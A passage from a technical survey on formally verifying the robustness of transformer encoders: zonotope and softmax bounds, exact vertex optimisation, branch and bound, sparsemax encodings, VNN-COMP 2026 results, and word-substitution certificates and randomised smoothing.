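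Zonotopes represent sums exactly but products only approximately, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes. Here $xy=1-0.01e^2$, and the squared term is not linear, so a simple verifier replaces it with a new direction of size 0.01 and gets the range 0.99 to 1.01. The true range is 0.99 to 1, and intervals give 0.81 to 1.21. Each product adds directions, so an encoder with millions of products would soon have too many. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* mentions that verifiers occasionally eliminate some to limit the number, and it traces the use of zonotopes for neural networks to 2018. That year, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, presented a zonotope verifier for networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The verifier's guarantees also covered floating-point arithmetic.

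*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to attention in a verifier called DeepT. Ordinary zonotopes let every direction vary independently, which suits a region where each coordinate has its own limit. DeepT extends them to regions that limit the total or Euclidean size of a change. The paper reports average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. DeepT also certified long texts in which synonyms may replace any of the words, in a hundredth to a thousandth of the time needed to try every combination.

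DeepT also uses the fact that softmax weights sum to one. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that Shi and colleagues did not enforce this constraint. Suppose three scores each lie between 0 and 1, and all three values are 1. The head then outputs exactly 1, because the weights sum to one. But each weight can range from 0.155 to 0.576, and a verifier that adds up the three ranges gets an output between 0.47 and 1.73. With 512 tokens, the output range grows to about 0.37 to 2.71.

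The constraint also helps with the toy encoder. Its final score is non-negative exactly when $\alpha_1a+\alpha_2b-b\ge1$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the weights. Because $\alpha_1+\alpha_2=1$, the left side equals $\alpha_1(a-b)$, in which $b$ appears only once. Using this form, interval arithmetic certifies the encoder up to a radius of 0.230 instead of 0.195.

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepT as more precise but slower than the verifier by Shi and colleagues.

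### Curved bounds on softmax

Both of these verifiers bound softmax in stages, with straight lines for the exponentials and another for the reciprocal of their sum, so the error from one stage carries into the next. Wei and colleagues instead use curved bounds wherever the curve's shape lets a solver minimise efficiently. A solver can do this over a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Softmax bounds define such a set if the lower bound is convex (curves upwards) and the upper bound is concave (curves downwards).

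Wei and colleagues build two families of bounds with this property. The exponential-reciprocal bounds keep the usual stages but replace the true curve with straight lines only where it bends the wrong way. The log-sum-exp bounds use the fact that the logarithm of an attention weight is a concave function of the scores. The upper bound can keep this function unchanged and needs a single chord to convert the logarithm back into a weight.

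With two tokens, a weight depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose this difference lies between −2 and 2. In the middle of the range the true weight is 0.5, and the formulas give these bounds:

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in stages | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

Wei and colleagues prove that the exponential-reciprocal bounds are never looser than the linear ones, for any number of tokens. The log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal upper bound. The log-sum-exp lower bound is also at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one for two tokens, but it can be looser for more.

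But a convex solver is slow. For ensembles of image classifiers without attention, it took about 92 seconds per handwritten digit with the curved bounds and 11 seconds with straight ones. For attention, Wei and colleagues therefore went back to CROWN, which accepts only linear bounds. They gave it planes tangent to the curved bounds at the middle of the score range. These planes are still tighter than the older ones because the verifier linearizes the function only once.

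They tested three attention networks on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, allowing each pixel to change by up to 5/256 of the brightness range. The older linear bounds certified 67.8%, 30.0% and 13.0% of the digits, from the smallest network to the largest. The best new variant certified 81.2%, 71.6% and 41.2%. On a transformer that classified movie reviews with 74% accuracy, the new bounds raised the certified share only from 45.0% to 47.2% at a radius of 0.1, and made no difference at 0.04. In that model, most of the looseness in the bounds probably came from steps other than softmax. The experiments don't include DeepT, so they don't directly compare curved bounds with zonotopes.

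Zhang and colleagues also bound softmax as a whole, but with a plane they compute directly. The plane has one slope per score, and they calculate each slope while holding every other score at one end of its range. This avoids considering a number of cases that grows exponentially with sentence length. They report radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues in similar time.

### The exact optimum over score intervals

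The methods above first bound the attention weights and then combine those bounds with the values. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, optimise the combination directly. At each row of attention, their verifier has an interval for every score $s_j$ and a coefficient $c_j$ for every softmax weight $p_j$, which describes how that weight affects the margin. It needs the extreme values of

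$$F=\sum_{j=1}^{K}c_j\,p_j.$$

A derivative shows where these are. Raising the score $s_i$ increases $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and decreases every other weight $p_j$ at the rate $p_ip_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_i}=p_i\,(c_i-F).$$

The weight $p_i$ is positive, so the derivative has the sign of $c_i-F$. Raising $s_i$ therefore increases $F$ if $c_i$ is above it and decreases $F$ if $c_i$ is below it. This sign cannot change as $s_i$ moves, because $F$ is a weighted average of $c_i$ and the other coefficients, and raising $s_i$ moves $F$ closer to $c_i$ but never past it. The best choice for each score is therefore one end of its interval, whatever the other scores are, so the optimum is at a corner of the box of intervals.

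With $K$ scores there are $2^K$ corners, but only a few can be optimal. At the maximum $F^*$, every score whose coefficient is above $F^*$ must be at its upper end, and every score whose coefficient is below $F^*$ must be at its lower end. (A score whose coefficient equals $F^*$ makes no difference.) After sorting the coefficients, the verifier only has to try the $K+1$ places where $F^*$ could fall among them. For 16 tokens, that means 17 candidates instead of 65,536. Running totals make each candidate quick to evaluate, so sorting takes most of the time.

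For example, take three scores between 0 and 1 with coefficients 1, 0 and −1. The candidates for the maximum are:

| Scores | Value of $F$ |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | $(e-1)/(e+2)\approx0.364$ |
| 1, 1, 0 | $(e-1)/(2e+1)\approx0.267$ |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The exact maximum is about 0.364. Bounding each weight separately gives $0.576-0.155\approx0.421$, which is too high because the first weight is 0.576 only when the middle score is 0, and the third is 0.155 only when the middle score is 1. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't help here, because a middle weight of about 0.268 brings the total to one.

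By symmetry, the exact minimum is −0.364, while separate bounds give −0.421. If the rest of the network adds 0.4 to the margin, the exact method proves robustness with a margin of at least 0.036. The separate bounds give a lower limit of −0.021, which is inconclusive.

No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the intervals can give a tighter bound, because a valid bound has to hold at every point of the box, including the corner where the optimum lies.

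### Certified rates and run times

Rezazadeh and Davoodi added this step to CROWN and tested it on image classifiers with a single attention block, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the table, the radius is the largest change to each pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The MNIST rows cover only images that the model classifies correctly. The rows for "full block" models, which also contain a feed-forward network, cover all test images.

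| Model | Accuracy | Radius | CROWN | With the exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 against 1, 16 tokens | 99.2% | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 against 1, 49 tokens | 99.3% | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 87.5% | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), full block | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, full block | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

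The gains are large when the task is easy and attention makes up most of the network. On harder tasks, the method still fails to certify most images at these radii, even though the models are tiny by current standards.

They also compared the method with slower ones. The first two rows below use small artificial attention blocks with 24 test cases each, and the other two use a model trained on MNIST. Branch and bound, the subject of the next section, splits an undecided region into smaller ones. It had 600 seconds per case.

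| Model and radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Exact softmax step | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, width 16, 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 tokens, width 32, 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| Residual attention, 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | 33.7% | not reported |
| Residual attention, 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% | not reported |

The exact step took less than 0.1 seconds per case in all four rows, while α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds and branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds. The third row is an exception to the abstract's claim that the method consistently matches or beats α-CROWN. In that row, adjusting slopes across the whole network helped more than solving softmax exactly.

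The speed advantage disappears on full blocks. In an MNIST test, plain CROWN took 0.11 seconds per image and the combined method took 1.13 seconds. Computing the intervals and coefficients took almost all of the combined method's time, while sorting and evaluating the candidates took only about 0.0002 seconds.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the experiments used ordinary floating point. For one set of Fashion-MNIST results, Rezazadeh and Davoodi checked that no certified margin was between 0 and 0.0001, where a small rounding error could reverse the verdict. This is reassuring, but it isn't a proof about the running program. They also describe a version of the softmax step that rounds every number in the safe direction.

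### The slack that remains

An exact softmax step cannot recover information that the verifier discarded earlier. The most important information lost is how the scores relate to each other. If the three scores in the example always rose and fell together, the weights would stay at one third each and the combination would always be 0, but the intervals alone still allow 0.364. The toy encoder has the same problem. Both of its scores depend on the second token's position coordinate $q$, but the intervals let $q$ be high in one score and low in the other. This accounts for the remaining difference between 0.230 and the exact radius of 0.257.

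The values cause slack as well, because the verifier replaces each coefficient with its lowest possible value, although an input that lowers one may raise another. It also finds the worst case for each row of attention separately and adds the results, even if no single input produces all of them. Any feed-forward network that follows needs its own linear bounds.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured some of these effects on very small examples. With a single row of attention, the lower bound was 0.205 below the true minimum. The value bounds caused 0.157 of this gap and the score intervals caused 0.048. In an example with two rows, the score intervals caused 0.228 of the gap and taking the minimum row by row caused 0.151.

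Slack can also grow much faster than the radius. For the 16-token MNIST model that separates 0 from 1, CROWN's average lower bound on the margin was 1.9 at a radius of 0.02, −8.3 at 0.03 and −74.5 at 0.05. With the exact softmax step, the average bounds at the same radii were 4.6, 2.4 and −2.1.

The number of tokens has a less consistent effect. On artificial score intervals, the exact step certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. But the trained MNIST model with 49 tokens was easier to certify than the one with 16. Its patches are smaller, so fewer changing pixels affect each token, which may outweigh the larger number of tokens.

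### What "unknown" means

A negative lower bound on the margin proves neither that the encoder is robust nor that any input in the region has a negative margin. The toy model is robust at radius 0.24 but not at 0.3, and interval arithmetic returns "unknown" for both.

This happened in the comparison with branch and bound. For the blocks of width 16, branch and bound certified 12 of the 24 cases, reported "unknown" for 10 and stopped with an error on 2. The exact softmax step certified 15 of the same 24. So at least three cases that branch and bound left undecided were robust, assuming rounding did not affect the result. For the blocks of width 32, the same was true of at least five.

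A certified rate is thus a lower limit on the share of robust inputs. To get an upper limit, an engineer can search for counterexamples, usually by following the gradient of the margin downwards. Verification and search also bound radii from below and above. For the three-layer Yelp encoder, the average true radius is between 0.072 and 1.090, and neither the verifier nor the search through the vocabulary can narrow that range.

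## How far complete search reaches

The toy encoder accepts every input within radius 0.24 of KV, but the interval bounds from the previous section return "unknown" for that region. A verifier can often settle such a case by splitting the region and bounding each part separately, a method called branch and bound.

### Splitting the region

The toy accepts an input when $\alpha_1(a-b)$ is at least 1, where $\alpha_1$ is the first token's attention weight and $a$ and $b$ are the first coordinates of the two tokens. At radius 0.24, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.967, which is slightly too low. Splitting the range of $q$, the second token's position coordinate, at 1 is enough to remove the doubt:

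| Range of $q$ | Lower bound on $\alpha_1(a-b)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.76 to 1.24 (whole region) | 0.967 |
| 0.76 to 1 | 1.007 |
| 1 to 1.24 | 1.220 |

Both halves pass, and together they cover the region, so the property holds.

In general, the verifier keeps a list of undecided parts. It takes one, chooses a quantity to split, and computes bounds for both halves. It discards a half if the bound proves the property there and otherwise puts it back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the answer is "holds". The verifier also runs the model on individual points and stops if it finds a violation. At radius 0.3, for example, the corner $a=0.7$, $b=-0.7$, $p=0.3$, $q=0.7$ gives 0.89, so the toy model rejects that input. If time runs out before the list is empty or a violation turns up, the answer is still "unknown".

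Splitting input ranges only works when there are few inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and halving each range once would create $2^{3072}$ parts, or about $10^{925}$. For images, verifiers usually split the ranges of numbers inside the network instead.

### Why the search ends for ReLU

A ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so splitting it there once removes all of its approximation error. In the worst case, the search splits all $k$ ReLUs and ends with the $2^k$ linear programs described earlier. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

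The verifier must also use the condition that defines each half. Take the margin $\max(0,x)-x/2$ from the previous section, where $x$ is now a number inside the network that lies between −1 and 1. In the half where $x\ge0$, the margin equals $x/2$. But a verifier that still lets $x$ fall to −1 gets a lower bound of −0.5, so the split hasn't improved the bound. β-CROWN, a 2021 method, subtracts $\beta x$ for some $\beta\ge0$. Since $x$ is not negative in this half, $x/2-\beta x$ is still a valid lower bound on the margin, and $\beta=\tfrac12$ makes it 0, the margin's exact minimum in this half.

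A finite search can still take too long. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six convolutional image classifiers trained to be certifiable. A leading verifier, limited to 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, including 14% of those about the worst network.

### Why it may never end for attention

Halving the range of one factor halves the largest possible gap between a product and the planes that bound it, but repeated halving never brings the gap to 0. For the exponential and the reciprocal in softmax, the gap also shrinks without reaching 0, because a shorter piece of a curve lies closer to its chord but is still curved.

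Small gaps are usually good enough. If the smallest margin in the region is positive, the bounds will prove it once the parts are small enough. If some input has a negative margin, a fine enough search will find such an input. The case is difficult when the smallest margin is exactly zero.

The toy reaches this case at a radius of about 0.25708, where it still accepts every input but the worst one only just passes. Any part containing that input has a lower bound slightly below 1, however thin the part is, so each split leaves another undecided part and the search never ends. Just below the critical radius the search ends, but it takes longer. One split is enough at radius 0.24, while at 0.257 the verifier has to halve the range of $q$ nine times.

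For softmax encoders, search is therefore complete only up to a tolerance. For example, a search that may stop once it has shown that the margin is above $-0.001$ will always finish eventually. Without a tolerance, no known method settles every tie, which is the same exponential-function problem as before. In practice, most searches hit their time limits long before ties matter.

### Branch and bound for general nonlinearities

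Most early branch-and-bound verifiers handled only ReLU. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to products, division, exponentials and smooth activation functions. The extension, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines CROWN's linear bounds with adjustable slopes (the α) and split conditions (the β). A later section covers the use of α,β-CROWN to certify circuits inside networks.

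For operations other than ReLU, the verifier has to decide where to split. GenBaB chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines over both parts. It computes these points in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took 746 seconds for a vision transformer, but this is only done once per model.

The verifier must also choose which number to split. Computing the full effect of every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it from linear bounds saved during the first pass. The same number can feed into several operations, so one split can tighten the bounds on all of them.

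Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. They tried to prove, within 300 seconds per image, that the label stays the same when every colour value can change by up to 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. They left out images that plain CROWN could certify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. The table gives the number of images certified.

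| Layers, heads | Images tested | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | Splitting any operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting raised the number of verified images from 22 to 242 of 300. Splitting only the ReLUs gave 235, so also splitting attention's own operations added just seven. The tiny radius is a likely reason, because a ReLU bound's error shrinks in proportion to the width of its input range, while a product bound's error shrinks with the square of the widths. ReLUs would therefore cause most of the error on very small regions, and products should matter more on larger ones.

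BERT uses GELU, so it has no ReLUs to split, but GenBaB can split GELUs. On four-layer feed-forward GELU networks without attention, it certified 82, 65 and 39 of 100 images at widths of 100, 200 and 500, compared with 44, 33 and 27 without splitting. Splitting helped least on the widest network.

### Tighter products through ReLU

Choosing better planes for the products can also refine an inconclusive bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu and colleagues, May 2026) does this with a method called BuFFeT, which combines the two lower planes that touch a product at opposite corners.

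If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, these planes are 0 and $x+y-1$. The product is above both, so it is also above the higher of the two:

$$xy\ \ge\ \max(0,\,x+y-1).$$

The right-hand side is a ReLU applied to $x+y-1$. It bounds the product more tightly than either plane, but it isn't linear, and carrying both planes through every layer would multiply the number of cases. BuFFeT therefore replaces the ReLU with a line whose slope $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, as verifiers do for ordinary ReLUs, so the bound becomes $\alpha(x+y-1)$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the plane that the 2020 transformer verifier always used, and $\alpha=1$ gives the other plane.

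Intermediate slopes can give a tighter bound than either plane. Suppose the rest of the network makes the margin $xy-(x+y)/2$. Either plane alone gives a lower bound of −1, while $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives −0.5, which is the true minimum. Upper bounds work the same way.

One version of BuFFeT uses a quick rule to pick a slope of 0 or 1 for each product, comparing how far the ReLU's input can go above and below zero. In the example, the input ranges from −1 to 1, so the two distances tie. The printed formulas always produce a tie if the verifier has only the ranges of the two factors, so the rule needs more information to give a sensible choice. The other version adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent until the bound on the margin becomes positive or time runs out.

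The tests used sentiment classifiers with one, two, three or six layers, and TinyBERT, a four-layer model distilled from BERT. All had ReLU activations, and the classifiers also used layer normalisation without the division. Each task allowed changes to the embedding of one word, with the total change limited by a radius. Liu and colleagues searched for the largest radius each method could certify, on 140 tasks per model. With one layer, the new bounds were hardly better than those of the 2020 verifier. With six layers, the optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and the quick rule up to 1.8 times as large. For TinyBERT, the largest increase was to about 2.7 times the earlier radius. These figures are the largest gains on individual tasks, not averages.

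The optimised version is much slower. The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest radius, using two GPUs.

| Model and data | 2020 verifier | Quick rule | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, SST | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 6 layers, SST | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| 6 layers, Yelp | 8.1 | 9.4 | 673 |
| TinyBERT, SST | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |
| TinyBERT, Yelp | 2.3 | 3.3 | 175 |

BuFFeT does not use splitting, so it remains incomplete. If the bound is still negative with the best slopes, the result is "unknown". BuFFeT derives its mixed planes using ReLU, but Shi and colleagues had already obtained the same family of planes in 2024 by interpolating between the two corners, and α,β-CROWN optimises them. The experiments compare BuFFeT only with the 2020 verifier, so they don't show whether it improves on α,β-CROWN.

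### Replacing softmax to get exact answers

A third approach changes the model to suit the solver. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replaced softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$p_i=\max(0,\ s_i-\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 0.6 and 0, the threshold is −0.2 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, compared with 0.65 and 0.35 under softmax. For the toy's scores of 0 and −2, sparsemax gives the first token all the weight.

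Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so an optimisation solver can represent it without exponentials. Binary variables (0 or 1) record the order of the scores, which scores stay above the threshold, and whether each ReLU is active. The products in attention become quadratic constraints, so the whole problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. The solver minimises the distance from the original input at which the label changes, which gives the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input. The verifiers in the previous section give only a lower bound on this distance.

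The search is again "exact" only up to tolerances. Gurobi, the commercial solver that Liao and colleagues used, handles products by branch and bound, using the same kind of planes as other verifiers, and it accepts small constraint violations. The encoding also decides whether a score receives any weight by comparing a test value with 0, but it excludes values strictly between 0 and $10^{-6}$, so the search would miss a counterexample in that range.

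The model predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane, from ten time steps with 14 measurements each. It has one layer with two heads of width 4 and a feed-forward network of width 8. Liao and colleagues count about 1,600 neurons across all the time steps, but the stated dimensions imply only about 840 parameters. The program still had about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones, even though only the last time step could change.

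On five test inputs, the solver averaged 2,367 seconds, and some runs reached the one-hour limit. Two shortcuts reduced the average to 223 seconds. One computes tight ranges for the sparsemax weights in advance. The other searches outwards in shells, first for changes of size up to 0.01, then between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. If time runs out, the shells already searched still give a certified radius.

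Exact distances also allow a fair comparison of architectures, because a short distance cannot result from a loose bound. Of 60 inputs, the transformer was more robust than a similarly sized feed-forward network on 26 and less robust on 32, although it was more accurate. Some transformer runs timed out, but only on inputs where the transformer had already been shown to be more robust. In a second test, with five models of each type, all 100 feed-forward cases were robust to changes of size 0.01, compared with 69 of 100 transformer cases.

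The proof does not cover softmax encoders. An engineer who wants this guarantee for a BERT-style model would have to retrain it with sparsemax and accept any change in behaviour. The sparsemax lane model, with linearised layer normalisation, reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the softmax version. This normalisation also differs from the standard kind because it leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The comparison comes from one small driving task, so it is unclear whether a large language encoder would do as well.

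### What the 2026 competition shows

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on equal-cost hardware. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. α,β-CROWN came first in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

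SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of what splitting contributes. It looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once, without branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Running without a GPU may explain some of the shortfall in proofs.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers list no incorrect results for it, but they don't check proofs. They accept an answer of "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

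These totals cover every type of network, and most of the questions concern fully connected or convolutional ones. The benchmark dedicated to encoders has two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| Questions | 100 | 100 |

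Each question is whether the label of one image stays the same when every colour value can change by up to 1/255, with a time limit of 100 seconds. Eight of the thirteen tools entered this benchmark, according to their own descriptions. The benchmark makes up only 6% of the questions, so the overall 94% is not its success rate. The best available guide is GenBaB's result of 242 out of 300 (81%) on similar models, with three times as much time per image.

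As in the GenBaB experiments, the organisers excluded images that a CROWN-like method certifies easily and images for which an attack finds a counterexample. A tool's success rate on the benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all images it could certify. And because few, if any, of the remaining images have counterexamples, a tool that wrongly answered "holds" would probably go unnoticed.

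The two models were designed to be easier to verify. They have few layers and heads, their training included attacks on the inputs, and they use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation applies a fixed scale and shift, so it is linear and adds no approximation error.

### The distance to BERT

BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has about 110 million parameters, roughly 1,450 times as many as the larger competition transformer. Incomplete methods have handled larger encoders than complete search has. If the six-layer sentiment classifier uses vectors of width 512 throughout, its layers hold about 9.4 million weights, about a ninth of the 85 million in BERT-base's layers. TinyBERT's layers hold about 4.6 million.

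| Encoder | Size | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure model with sparsemax | about 840 parameters | one of ten time steps, total change up to 0.05 | exact distance to a changed label, if the solver finishes |
| Competition vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | every colour value, up to 1/255 | proof or counterexample, if the search finishes |
| Six-layer sentiment classifier | about 9.4 million weights in its layers | embedding of one word | a certified radius, without complete search |

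All three rows concern local robustness around one input at a time. Although the image region is small, it contains up to $3^{3072}$ different image files, or about $10^{1466}$, so a proof covers far more than any test could. The proof does not cover a photograph taken from a slightly different angle.

The computation a search needs depends more on how many nonlinear operations the input region leaves undecided than on the network's size. The competition also includes a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, more than BERT-base has, but some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change. For a 20-token sentence, BERT-base evaluates GELU 737,280 times, in addition to the millions of products inside attention, and one split cannot make any of these operations exactly linear.

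## Which properties can be checked

All the proofs in the previous section concern small numerical changes to one input. Users of a text classifier usually care about other things, such as whether replacing a word with a synonym can change the label or whether the model ever breaks a rule. The table lists four kinds of specification for a classifier $f$, from easiest to hardest to verify. $w$ is a text, $w_i$ is its $i$-th word, and $S(w_i)$ is a list of words permitted in that position, including $w_i$ itself.

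| Specification | Formula | Method | What a success proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ball around an image or embedding | $f(x)=f(x_0)$ if $\lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon$ | linear bounds, branch and bound | the label holds at every point of the ball |
| Word substitution | $f(w')=f(w)$ if every $w'_i\in S(w_i)$ | bounds on an enclosing region | the label holds for every combination of listed words |
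| | | randomised smoothing | the same for a smoothed version of $f$, with a stated probability |
| Rule over whole texts | $\varphi(w)$ holds if $f$ accepts $w$ and $w$ has at most $n$ tokens | exhaustive runs or a solver | no text of up to $n$ tokens breaks the rule |
| Meaning, such as "detects toxicity" | none | none | – |

An explanation of a prediction can also be a specification. Finding such an explanation usually requires many queries about balls or substitutions, and therefore more computation than a single robustness proof.

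### Balls around pixels and embeddings

For a text, the specification also has to name the set $P$ of positions whose embeddings may move. Shi and colleagues, who built the 2020 transformer verifier, require the right class $c$ to keep the higher score:

$$y_c(X)-y_{1-c}(X)>0\quad\text{if}\quad \lVert x_i-x_{0,i}\rVert\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for } i\in P\ \text{ and }\ x_i=x_{0,i}\ \text{ for } i\notin P.$$

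Perturbing more words makes the proof harder. The average certified radius of the three-layer encoders fell from 0.072 to 0.035 on Yelp and from 0.173 to 0.083 on SST when two words were perturbed instead of one, even though the two-word tests used shorter sentences.

A small ball around an image contains many real image files, but a ball around a word embedding may contain no other word. The vocabulary is finite, so every word has a nearest neighbour at some distance, and any smaller ball contains only the word itself. A certificate for such a ball shows that the encoder is numerically stable but covers no change a person could type.

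Enlarging the ball until it reaches another word adds far more volume to verify, because the ball grows in every direction at once. Shi and colleagues' embeddings have 256 coordinates, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, and nearly all of the new volume contains no words.

If only one word may change, an engineer can check every possible replacement without a verifier by running the encoder once for each word in the vocabulary. These 30,000 runs take little compute. Shi and colleagues did not extend their search for label-changing words to two or more positions because the number of combinations grows too fast.

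### Lists of permitted words

Giving each position a fixed list of allowed words restricts the specification to real text. A 20-word sentence with 5 choices for each word, including the original, has $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion. An encoder that reads 1,000 sentences per second would need about 3,000 years to read them all. If an attacker may change at most three words, there are only 76,081 versions, and testing them all takes 76 seconds and proves the property if every version passes.

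The guarantee's usefulness depends on the quality of the synonym lists. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) counts two words as synonyms if their GloVe vectors, which come from statistics of word use, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so the method first adjusts the vectors to move them apart. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) point out in *S-GBT* that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's list, which is often unrealistic.

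A verifier can cover all combinations of permitted words at once by enclosing the words' embeddings in a continuous region. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses an interval for each coordinate, which gives a box. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex set that contains them.

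Suppose the permitted words have embeddings (1.0, 0.2), (1.4, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.1), and a unit in the first layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first. For these words it outputs 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. A linear function on a convex hull takes its extreme values at the corners, so the hull gives the exact range, 0.7 to 0.8. The box gives a wider range, 0.2 to 1.3, because it also contains points outside the hull, such as (0.8, 0.6), that mix coordinates from different words. After the first layer, both methods use interval arithmetic.

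Interval bounds are loose, but training can tighten them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* trains the network to minimise the upper bound on its loss. Ye and colleagues tested both interval methods on IMDB film reviews, allowing substitutions at every word. Certified accuracy, the share of reviews with a correct and certified label, was 79.74% for the box method and 78.74% for the hull method. On Amazon reviews, it was 14.00% and 12.36%.

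Those networks were shallow and convolutional. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) lists no interval result for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth and become useless. The zonotope verifier DeepT certified encoders against synonym substitution without randomness, but those encoders were much smaller than BERT.

Recent work on training for deterministic certificates has not closed this gap. Bouri and colleagues train a model to have small first and second derivatives, which limits how much a substitution can change the output. They report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo questions, about 23 percentage points above a method that limits only first derivatives. But they derive the bounds only for LSTMs (an older recurrent design) and convolutional networks. Their printed bound adds a second-order term to a first-order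 bound that already holds over the whole input region. The extra term can only loosen the bound, so any improvement must come from how training changes the model.

### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth by treating the encoder as a black box. It creates many random variants of a text, runs the encoder on each, and returns the most frequent label. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier rather than to the encoder itself.

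In Ye and colleagues' version, each word $x$ has a set $P_x$ of possible random replacements, which is usually larger than its synonym list. Let $g(w,c)$ be the probability that the encoder gives label $c$ to a random variant of $w$. An attacker who replaces a word with a synonym changes the set from which the replacement comes, but the old and new sets overlap. If they have the same size and share a fraction $q$ of their members, one can pair up the random draws so that both produce the same word with probability $q$. With independent draws at each position, the original and the altered text produce the same variant with probability at least $\prod_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the smallest overlap for any permitted change to word $i$. Whenever the variants are the same, the encoder gives them the same label. Therefore

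$$\lvert g(w',c)-g(w,c)\rvert\ \le\ 1-\prod_i q_i .$$

The attack can lower the top label's probability by at most this amount and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so the label is safe if its lead is more than twice the right-hand side. For example, if three words have an overlap of 0.9 and the others have an overlap of 1, the right-hand side is $1-0.9^3=0.271$. The top label is then safe if it leads by more than 54.2 percentage points, as it does in a split of 78% to 22%.

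The bound depends only on the overlaps, however many layers the encoder has. To make the overlaps large, Ye and colleagues link words through chains of synonyms and take up to $K$ words from each linked group. If a group has at most $K$ words, all its members share the same set. The smoothed classifier then gives exactly the same score to every version of the sentence that stays within such groups, but it also loses any distinction in meaning between their members. Results for a convolutional network on IMDB show this trade-off:

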